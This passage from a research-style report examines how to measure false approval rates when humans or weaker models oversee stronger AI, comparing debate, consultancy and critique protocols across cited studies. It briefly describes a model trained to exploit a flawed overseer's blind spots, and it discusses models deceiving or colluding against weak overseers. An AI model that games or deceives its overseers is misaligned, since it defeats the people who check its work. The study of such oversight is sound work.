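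Pairing helps more when the protocols agree more strongly about which answers are difficult. By Miller's formula, if two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. Model overseers can also judge each answer many times without remembering it, so researchers can average the verdicts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that researchers who combine pairing with averaging can detect differences several times smaller.

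People remember questions they have judged, so nobody should judge the same question under both protocols. Instead, each overseer can judge half the questions in consultancy and the other half in debate, with the halves swapped for other overseers. The researchers then have to account for repeated verdicts by the same person, which the interval and test above do not account for.

Kwon shows that treating repeated attempts at the same case as independent can make a difference look more certain than it is. Two versions of a code-review system each searched for planted defects in the same eight cases, three times per case. The first version found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts and the second in 14. Treating the attempts as independent gave a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the versions were equally good. But the three attempts at a case usually had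 the same result. When Kwon compared whole cases, the first version did better on five and worse on none, and the p-value rose to 0.0625. Another attempt at each case would have helped little. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases.

When a comparison is inconclusive, researchers should report the smallest difference their experiment could reliably have detected. Elasky and colleagues do this for two pairs of models where debate had no measurable effect on macro-F1. Their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points for one pair and 5 points for the other, so smaller effects remain possible. They also ran about 30 comparisons, enough that one or two would probably reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. Researchers who run this many should name their main comparison in advance or apply a stricter standard to all of them.

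### Macro-F1 or both error rates

Macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, can be the same for very different combinations of errors. Consider two protocols that each judge 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones:

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| False rejections | 80 (10%) | 24 (3%) |
| Error among approvals | 2.7% | 7.2% |
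| Macro-F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Protocol B approves three times as many wrong answers as Protocol A, but the two have the same macro-F1. Which protocol is better depends on how harmful each type of error is. A causes less total harm if one false approval is more than 1.4 times as harmful as one false rejection.

Macro-F1 also changes with the wrong-answer share. Protocol A's score would be 0.90 if half of the answers were wrong and 0.71 if one in twenty were, even though the overseers' accuracy on each kind of answer would be the same in both cases. Scores from experiments with different wrong-answer shares are therefore not comparable. The two approval rates don't depend on the wrong-answer share, and a reader can combine them with any share and any weights for the two kinds of error.

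Readers also need to check the denominator of a published rate. Elasky and colleagues report that debate cut the "false positive rate" by 7.3 to 10 percentage points for the three pairs of models that benefited. Their tables calculate this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers approved by the number of all answers, right or wrong. On 120 logic puzzles, for example, Gemini 3 Flash approved 22 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro in consultancy and 10 in debate, so the published rate fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. Only 45 of the 120 answers were wrong, so the false approval rate fell from 49% to 22%, a drop of 27 percentage points instead of 10. By the same calculation, the false approval rate fell from about 70% to 47% for the two Claude Opus models and from about 61% to 33% for the larger pair of Qwen models.

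### What to report

The minimum report for the ten overseers' experiment would look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule for approval, and when the researchers fixed it | Confidence of 75% or more, fixed after the pilot |
| Source of the wrong answers | The model's own mistakes |
| False approval rate, with counts | 20 of 200 wrong answers (10%) |
| True approval rate, with counts | 720 of 800 right answers (90%) |
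| Number of overseers and verdicts per person | 10 overseers, each judging 20 wrong and 80 right answers |
| Intraclass correlation for wrong answers | 0.1 |
| 95% interval for the false approval rate, adjusted for repeated verdicts | 4.9% to 19.3% |
| Answers that experts checked | All 1,000; otherwise the shares of approved and rejected answers, and how the researchers chose them |
| Wrong-answer share | 20% in the experiment, 5% expected in use |
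| Error among approvals | 2.7% in the experiment, 0.6% expected in use |
| Comparison with another protocol on the same wrong answers | 12 approved only in consultancy, 2 only in debate |

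## What experiments with human overseers found

Papers on experiments with human overseers usually report accuracy but not the false approval rate, which readers can work out for some designs. Every two-choice debate includes one wrong answer, so the false approval rate is the share of debates in which the overseer picks it. When half of the answers in consultancy are wrong, accuracy equals ½ + (*T* − *F*)/2, where *T* and *F* are the true and false approval rates. Readers can calculate the difference between these rates from accuracy, but not the rates themselves.

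### Debates about hidden stories

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make overseers more accurate on questions about QuALITY stories, according to Carro and colleagues. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that overseers who could not see the story were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the overseers' errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

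In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found the same advantage for debate with language models as the debaters. It also found that stronger consultants made overseers less accurate because they won agreement more often. By the formula above, this drop in accuracy means that the stronger consultants raised the false approval rate by more than the true approval rate.

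### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, people working with a model outscored both the model alone and unassisted people. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the transcripts and proposes a simpler explanation for much of the gain on MMLU, the set of exam questions: participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

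People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They were also less accurate when they restarted the conversation, which was supposed to help them catch contradictions. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

To see how much this strategy can achieve, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions. Working alone, the person guesses on the other 60 and gets 55 right in total. With a model, the person accepts its answers to those 60 without checking them.

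| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong answers from the model | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers on questions the person knows | 16 | 1 |
| False approval rate | 60% (24 of 40) | 90% (9 of 10) |
| Accuracy of the person with the model | 76% | 91% |

With the earlier model, the scores are close to the real MMLU results of 57% for people alone, 57% for the model alone and 75% for the two together, even though this person never evaluates an argument. The later model has learned most of what the person knows, so the person catches almost none of its remaining mistakes, although their combined accuracy has risen.

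The transcripts do not prove that participants worked this way. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the figures don't show that questioning the model caused the mistakes. *Confirmation bias* claims only that deference may explain some of the improvement. It found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY, where participants could not have known the stories in advance, so something else must explain the gain there.

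### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* also describes two new experiments on overseers who know that a model is usually right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants could question the model freely but could not search the web. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

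After these conversations, participants were right 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer to every question.

Each participant had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, so the false approval rate can be estimated. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, participants reached the right answer on 72 of these 192 questions. They therefore approved at most 120 wrong answers, or 62.5%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 69%. The true rate may be a little lower because the 120 includes anyone who ended up undecided at exactly 50%.

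The overall accuracy implies that participants kept about 473 of the model's 576 right answers, a true approval rate of about 82%. They corrected 72 of the model's mistakes but did not accept about 103 of its right answers. About 20% of the answers they approved were wrong, compared with 25% for someone who accepted everything.

The 72 corrections also overstate how well the questioning worked. In 20 of those conversations, the model supported the right answer, so the participant had no wrong answer to catch. In another 12, the participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, participants drew out contradictions or combined what they had learned to reach the right answer. Questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* warns that looking for contradictions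 would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

Reading arguments for both answers made people less inclined to follow the model. The odds they gave its answer roughly tripled over the conversation, while the other participants' odds rose fivefold. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, so they approved fewer wrong answers. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 omits it and describes the experiment as preliminary. A new experiment should specify false approvals as its main outcome in advance.

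### Checking an answer online

The main experiment gave overseers more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 two-choice questions correctly.

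Final accuracy was 74% without the guiding questions and 73% with them, so neither group beat the 75% available from accepting every answer.

Participants gave probabilities before seeing the model's answer, after seeing it and again after their research. The research was supposed to expose wrong answers, but on average it increased participants' confidence in the model's answer whether that answer was right or wrong. They could tell the two apart to some extent, because by the end the odds they gave the model's answer had grown about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

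The participants' written explanations suggest why. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not follow the legal material and accepted the model's answer because they believed it was usually right.

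*Confirmation bias* attributes the rise to people's tendency to look for and favor information that fits what they already believe. Some increases in confidence would be reasonable, since a careful search that finds no error is evidence for an answer. But if people correctly weighed what they found, research should lower their average confidence in wrong answers when it is measured in log-odds, as it was here.

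Misleading sources could also have produced the rise. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the most accessible web pages may point to the wrong answer, which could mislead even people who had never seen the model's answer. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people to research the same questions before they see GPT-4's answer. Results from the study's ten participants who worked without AI can't distinguish the two explanations, because the group was so small and the researchers recruited it separately.

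The guiding questions did not help. For the 12 wrong answers, specialists judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. Both groups moved towards the model's wrong answers by the same amount, but the group with guiding questions moved less towards its right answers.

Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose after research in both waves, even though the 39 participants in the second wave earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop researching early or continue beyond 20 minutes. The guiding questions lowered accuracy in the first wave but made no clear difference in the second.

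The paper gives no false approval rate for this experiment, and overall accuracy alone is not enough to calculate one. With a quarter of the answers wrong, *F* = 3*T* + 1 − 4*A*, where *F* is the false approval rate, *T* is the share of right answers that participants accepted, and *A* is accuracy. At an accuracy of 74%, the false approval rate is 59% if participants accepted 85% of right answers, and 89% if they accepted 95%. Publishing how many right and wrong answers participants approved and rejected would remove this uncertainty.

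The 106 participants gave 1,272 verdicts on wrong answers, but these covered only 12 different mistakes. In the paper's statistical model, questions differed from one another about three times as much as participants did. A repeat of this experiment would therefore gain more from new questions than from new participants.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Participants in *Confirmation bias* saw the model's conclusion before they looked for evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested what happens when people see the evidence without the conclusion. The researchers asked online workers to judge the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, and scored their answers against labels from high-quality human raters. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence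 score. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right on 87.7% and an unassisted worker on 75.1%. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of those, while a majority vote of unassisted workers was right on 71.3%. Because the people were more accurate than the AI on these sentences, the experiment tests whether a weaker assistant misleads people, not whether they can oversee a stronger model.

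The table shows how often individual workers were right, depending on whether the fact-checker's verdict was right.

| What workers saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
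| Overall verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
| Overall verdict alone | Significantly better | No significant change |
| Search results alone | No significant change | No significant change |
| Full arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The fullest explanations helped most when the fact-checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, to 73.3%. The evidence for this is moderate, because Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance and a p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. Arguments for both verdicts avoided the harm from the fact-checker's errors but brought no benefit, perhaps because workers ignored them.

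These results show how often workers made the same mistake as the fact-checker, but not the false approval rate, which is the share of Gemini's inaccurate sentences that workers called accurate. Workers who saw the quotations were wrong on 36% of the sentences the fact-checker misjudged, but unassisted workers, who never saw its output, were wrong on 38.5%. Agreeing with a wrong verdict therefore doesn't prove that someone deferred to it. Researchers need an unassisted group to measure how much the assistance added to these errors.

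Jain and colleagues also let the fact-checker judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people. This combination judged 89.3% of all sentences correctly when workers had no assistance and 91.3% when they saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Some of the gain from quotations may come from practice, since the assisted workers took part later and could have done the task before. In an even later round, unassisted workers had improved enough for the combination to reach 90.3%. By then quotations no longer helped, and showing people the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no assistance.

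How researchers handle unfinished judgments can also change the false approval rate. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong rating. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to decide whether each court case met a list of requirements, with or without AI recommendations. When time ran out, the website marked any remaining requirements as satisfied. In such a design, overseers who run out of time can give false approvals without making a decision, so researchers should report these cases separately.

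### Starting from a false belief

An overseer's prior beliefs about the subject can influence a verdict as much as trust in the model does. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Human overseers were 4–10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The improvement was 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 but only 4.7% among skeptics who had initially misjudged the claims. The people most likely to approve a false claim therefore seem to have benefited least.

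Carro and colleagues balanced participants' initial beliefs in advance, so that about half of the people in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements in each exchange. Each participant judged only one exchange, so no one's habits could affect several verdicts.

| | Right before | Right after |
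|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement in debate was statistically significant, while consultancy made no clear difference. However, the debate group began well below 50%, and people who changed their answers at random would also have moved towards 50%. Judging from the percentages, 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With so few people, the 95% interval for final accuracy in debate is about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The interval for debate's nine-point lead over consultancy is −6 to 24 points. The result is encouraging for debate but does not show that it is better than consultancy on these questions.

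Each debate included one false statement, so the false approval rate was 42%. If half of the statements assigned in consultancy were false, the accuracy formula gives a true approval rate about 2.5 points below the false approval rate, meaning the overseers agreed with false statements about as often as with true ones.

Confidence after a debate was a useful but weak guide to whether a person's verdict was right. Among people who had read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of the most confident 28%. When separate votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy was 46% before the debates and 65% afterwards. Group discussion added nothing to the gain from reading the debate.

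### Which differences come from the protocol

The rates from these experiments are not a ranking of protocols:

| Experiment | Overseers' disadvantage | Source of wrong answers | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation bias*, questioning the model | Little knowledge, no web access | GPT-3.5's own mistakes | At most 62.5% |
| *Confirmation bias*, online research | Little knowledge, about 20 minutes to research | GPT-4's own mistakes | Cannot be calculated from overall accuracy |
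| Jain and colleagues, quotations shown | None on the 280 sentences | Fact-checker's own mistakes | 36%, counting "can't confidently assess" |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Unfamiliar topics | Assigned statements | 42% |

Debate's 42% and the 62.5% for questioning a model are not directly comparable, because the two experiments used different people, questions and models, and presented the wrong answers differently. In *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that the model was usually right, while a person reading a debate sees the same model defend both sides and has no single answer to defer to.

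We can be most confident that the protocol caused a difference when one experiment compares protocols on the same questions with similar overseers. The evidence that debate beats consultancy on hidden stories comes from this kind of comparison, as does Jain and colleagues' finding that verdicts with explanations increase reliance on a wrong fact-checker. Rahman and colleagues' comparison also favors debate, although how much it helped depended on people's prior beliefs.

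Consultancy is easy for other protocols to beat when the consultant is assigned wrong answers to argue for. If half the assigned answers are wrong, an overseer who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, so a score of 73% looks successful. In *Confirmation bias*, where the model chose its own answers, 73% was slightly worse than accepting everything. According to the paper, no known published test had shown human overseers doing better with another protocol than with open consultancy by a frontier model. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't such a test, because their consultant also argued for assigned statements.

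The task and the overseers' experience can change the results even when the protocol stays the same. Participants in the 2022 study questioned the same model about exam questions and stories, but longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy only on the exam questions. In Jain and colleagues' study, the same quotations helped workers in one round but made no difference once they had more practice. An experiment with newly recruited overseers may therefore poorly estimate the false approval rate of people who do the work every day.

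## Using weaker models as overseers

Experiments with people take weeks to set up, and judging one hard question can take a person tens of minutes. Researchers who want faster results often give the non-expert's role to a language model weaker than the one it oversees, which is called artificial sandwiching. Elasky and colleagues estimate that debates on 976 programming problems cost about $58 in model charges, not counting the initial answers. At ten minutes per verdict, judging them would have taken people about 160 hours.

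The weaker model must be unable to do the task reliably by itself, yet good enough to make a real attempt at the overseer's job. It should also use only methods that people could use later. For example, it can use a critic's written objections, because a person could read them too, but it shouldn't average 50 verdicts made with no memory of each other, because a person would remember the earlier ones.

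Another difficulty is that the two models may have no conflict for oversight to deal with. If the stronger model always tries to help, the weaker one may do best by accepting whatever it proposes. Researchers can create a conflict by assigning the stronger model a wrong answer to defend in a debate, or by corrupting its advice at a known rate, for instance with a chess program that sometimes recommends a bad move. But they can count false approvals without a conflict, because even a helpful model makes mistakes.

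*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, was an early broad test. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, such as code and questions with images. Even in the version where one debater chose its own answer, the other had to argue against that answer, whether or not it was right.

### Debate with a critic that may agree

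Elasky and colleagues removed that requirement. In their proposer-critic debate, the stronger model plays both roles, and the critic may agree with the proposer's answer. Each role makes two speeches before the weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. They compare this protocol with open consultancy, which has no critic.

The questions came from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The overseer sees the whole problem and answer, so debate cannot help merely by revealing text the overseer hasn't seen.

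The table shows the results for all five pairings of an overseen model and an overseer. The last two columns convert the paper's shares of all answers into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers. The conversions are approximate because the consultancy and debate runs did not match perfectly.

| Overseen model, overseer | Task | Solved alone | Wrong approvals among all answers, consultancy to debate | False approval rate | Right answers rejected |
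|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 16.0% to 8.7% | 61% to 33% | 5% to 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 18.3% to 8.3% | 49% to 22% | 1% to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 27.7% to 18.5% | 70% to 47% | 4% to 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 13.5% to 13.5% | 42% to 42% | 7% to 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 13.3% to 14.9% | 38% to 43% | 16% to 12% |

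On the first three pairings, debate cut the false approval rate by 23 to 28 percentage points without causing more false rejections. On the other two, it had no significant effect on macro-F1. Even where debate helped, the overseers approved between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the overseer is when it sees only the answer. The overseer must also check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

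They measure the critic's advantage in macro-F1. False approval rates, converted in the same way as before, show where it comes from:

| Overseen model | Critic | Overseer seeing only the answer | Overseer after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 64% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 40% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 32% | 43% |

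The larger Qwen critic and the Gemini critic approved far fewer wrong answers than their overseers did alone, and debate lowered the overseers' false approval rates to near those of the critics. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen critics approved more wrong answers than their overseers did alone, so they could do little to help them.

Claude Opus's critic also approved more wrong answers than the overseer did alone, but it was much better at recognizing right ones, rejecting about 3% of them while the overseer alone rejected 35%. Debate therefore made the verdicts more accurate overall, but more wrong answers got through than when the overseer saw no argument (47% against 40%). Its false approval rate was low only compared with consultancy, where the proposer's one-sided defense raised the rate to 70%. Someone willing to have a third of the right answers rejected might prefer to show this overseer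 the answer without any argument.

A more obvious predictor, whether the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict whether debate would help. The stronger model was better at checking in every pairing, including the two where debate did not help.

To see whether overseers checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude model review transcripts of correct verdicts. In the three pairings that benefited, the overseer did its own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. This share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss, and from 67% to 53% for the smaller Qwen pairing. No person has verified the Claude model's labels, so the size of the gpt-oss drop is more informative than any single percentage.

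Two transcripts show the difference. One program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, but it accepted totals too small for any such tree. Without a critic, the larger Qwen pairing's overseer reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the overseer recalculated it, tried a three-node tree of its own and rejected the program. In the other transcript, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss overseer that a program failed when the input was zero. The overseer approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special case for zero that the code did not contain.

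### Rebuttals, prompts and stronger overseers

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's initial assessment. In the three pairings that benefited, overseers who saw only the answer and that assessment gave the same verdict on 94–99% of questions as they did after a full debate. A single critique also takes less computation than a debate. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not produce the same benefit, so the extra text alone does not explain the critic's contribution.

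The later speeches raised the false approval rate of the weakest overseer, Qwen3-4B, from about 32% to 43%. They switched 104 of its verdicts from rejection to approval and only 28 from approval to rejection. Macro-F1 does not reflect this harm because false rejections fell, which kept the score roughly level. The experiment tested only verdicts on finished answers, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

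The size of debate's advantage also depended on the overseer's instructions. The original prompt told overseers to distrust the proposer's defense and devise their own tests. This sometimes led the Qwen overseer to invent faults, and in one case it rejected a correct program for an error that the line above had already prevented. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen overseer's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 but barely changed its score in debate, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When Qwen3.5-122B itself served as the overseer, the lead was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, which could be chance. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss overseer's scores under every protocol, partly because more of its verdicts were unreadable. Debate may therefore show a large advantage only because the overseer had poor instructions for working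 without it.

The two conditions remain a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because the experiment covered only five pairings. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the data cannot show whether either one is enough on its own. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, so a broader difference in ability could explain why only they benefited. Pairing a strong critic with an overseer that rarely checks anything would help separate these explanations.

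### Letting the stronger models reach agreement

If weak overseers struggle to judge a dispute, the stronger models could try to settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using difficult exam questions that two models had answered differently, one of them correctly. The models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model gave the final answer.

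The experiment used 620 questions, two pairs of stronger models and two small overseers, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over all combinations of models and question sets, the overseers were right:

- 19.6% of the time alone
- 49.2% after a debate
- 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models
- 62.1% after the models tried to resolve their disagreement.

Always taking the better model's initial answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, but an overseer would have to know which model was better. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions chosen so that each model was initially right about half the time. On these questions, disagreement resolution averaged about 59%, compared with 42% for debate, so its advantage does not come only from deferring to the better model.

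However, the overseer contributed almost nothing. When GPT-4o-mini was the overseer, the models agreed on an answer to 607 questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted that answer 605 times. The published accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those shared answers were wrong. Even if the two answers it didn't accept were both wrong, its false approval rate was about 99%. The protocol improved the answers that reached the overseer but did not enable it to reject wrong ones.

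Jiang and colleagues assume that the stronger models are trying to find the truth, and warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer. Two models trying to deceive this overseer would rarely fail. The chosen questions also leave out cases where both models started with the same wrong answer. In those cases, the models would have no disagreement to resolve, and the overseer would probably approve their answer.

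Disagreement resolution beat debate by the widest margin when the overseer was weakest, and debate did slightly better with stronger overseers. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' findings, since a dispute is useful only to an overseer with some ability to check arguments.

### Programming the overseer's flaws

The weaknesses of a small language model are hard to list, but an experimenter can also build an overseer whose weaknesses are known, as in an experiment based on the party game Codenames. A language model had to give a clue that would lead its partner to good words and away from bad ones. The partner was a fixed program that guessed words in order of similarity to the clue, and the true score was the number of good words it guessed before its first bad one.

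The overseers were short programs that estimated this score, and the experimenters gave some of them flaws, such as skipping some of the bad words. Under consultancy, the model listed the words its clue was meant to suggest, so the overseer no longer had to search the good words. Under critique, a second model named a bad word that the partner would guess too early, so the overseer no longer had to search the bad words. Each protocol fully made up for the omission it was designed for, but neither helped an overseer whose comparisons between words were biased.

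The programs' design guarantees this pattern, so it is not evidence about how well people would do. But it suggests that researchers who claim a protocol will work beyond their experiment should explain which weakness the protocol makes up for and why people will have the same weakness on the real task.

The experimenters also trained the language model to exploit the flaws by rewarding it for scoring higher with the flawed overseer than with an unflawed one. When the overseer estimated scores directly and ignored one of the four bad words, this extra reward lowered the true score by about 0.65 words, from a typical score of about three, but lowered the overseer's estimate by only about 0.05. Under consultancy, it took a more serious flaw and twice the extra reward to lower the true score by about 0.3. An ordinary sandwiching experiment, in which nothing rewards the model for exploiting the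 overseer, could miss this difference between protocols.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A weaker model may approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Suppose an overseer checks four-choice questions by solving them and approving any answer that matches its own, and it is right on 70% of all questions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the stronger model's, it also misses 30% of the questions the stronger model missed, and it picks the same wrong option on a third of those. Its false approval rate is then 10%. If it instead misses 60% of the questions the stronger model missed, and picks the same wrong option on two-thirds of those, its false approval rate is 40%, although its overall accuracy can still be 70%.

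Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes. They started from an existing statistic called error consistency:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues changed the statistic to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to every option.

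They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' free-text answers to hard exam questions from MMLU-Pro. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

One example allows a rough estimate of false approvals. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which was right on only 41% of the questions in multiple-choice form. The judged answers were given without options to choose from, so probably no more than 41% of them were right. If so, at least 59 of every 100 answers were wrong and the judge approved at least 30 of those, a false approval rate of at least 51%. The same judge approved only 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another developer that was right on 51% of the multiple-choice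 questions.

Shared mistakes also seem to become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer or built on the same architecture. It notes that some wrong options may be closer to being right, so better models may have good reason to choose them. Both papers rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, and neither shows how often models share a mistake in a long argument.

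This evidence matters for the debate results because every pairing in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues came from a single developer, and the proposer and critic were the same model. Shared blind spots may be one reason the critics approved 22% to 53% of the wrong answers. Repeating the experiment with a similarly capable critic from another developer would test this.

### Whether a model errs like a person

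An overseer from the same family as the overseen model may approve mistakes that a person would catch, and the experiment would then overstate the false approval rate for people. But people have weaknesses that models lack. They get tired, and their beliefs about a disputed subject can affect their verdicts, as the experiments on COVID-19 claims showed. Models also have biases, such as preferring longer answers or whichever answer comes first, though Goel and colleagues note that human raters sometimes share these.

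According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier research found that strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. That agreement rate is weak evidence about false approvals, because if 10% of answers are wrong, a person and a model could agree on 90% of all verdicts while disagreeing on every wrong answer.

We have little direct evidence on whether people and models approve the same wrong answers. Researchers first used error consistency to compare people with programs that classify images. Goel and colleagues cite later work in which programs trained on more data made mistakes more like people's, but recognizing objects is very different from judging an argument. Carro and colleagues had both people and weaker models judge debates, and concluded that only the people corrected their judgments. The human improvement was uncertain, so this result only suggests that a protocol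 might fail with model overseers and still help people.

Researchers can test whether a weaker model can stand in for human overseers by giving both the same wrong answers under the same protocol. Suppose there are 200 wrong answers and each kind of overseer approves 40 of them, a false approval rate of 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should have about 8 approvals in common, and κ is zero. The model's rate then matches the human rate in this experiment, but its approvals don't help predict which answers mislead people. If the two overseers have 30 approvals in common, κ is about 0.69, and the model is a much better stand-in.

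The test should cover at least two protocols, because a model can match people under one and not under another. Researchers comparing 20 versions of a critic's instructions could use model overseers to choose the best two, then have people judge the same answers with each. If people approve fewer wrong answers with the version the models did better with, the researchers have some reason to trust the models' ranking of the other 18.

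## What cannot be measured without an expert answer key

Suppose a model answers 1,000 research questions that no expert can settle, and overseers approve 800 of the answers. The researchers know the approval rate, but they cannot sort the approvals into right and wrong ones. As before, the approval rate *A* combines the wrong-answer share *w* with the false and true approval rates, *F* and *T*:

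*A* = *wF* + (1 − *w*)*T*

Without an answer key, researchers have one equation with three unknowns, and very different situations can produce the same approval rate:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers submitted | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 40 (20%) | 260 (65%) |
| Right answers approved | 760 of 800 (95%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| All answers approved | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
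| Error among approvals | 5% | 32.5% |

Someone who acts on an approved answer would be misled one time in 20 in the first case and almost one time in three in the second. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind wouldn't reveal which case is true, because both predict the same approval rate. Ten thousand verdicts would only pin down that rate to within about one percentage point.

Knowing how many answers are wrong isn't enough to calculate the false approval rate. Suppose overseers approved 80% of all answers, and researchers knew that 20% of the answers were wrong. If the overseers approved every right answer, the false approval rate would be zero. If they approved right and wrong answers equally often, it would be 80%.

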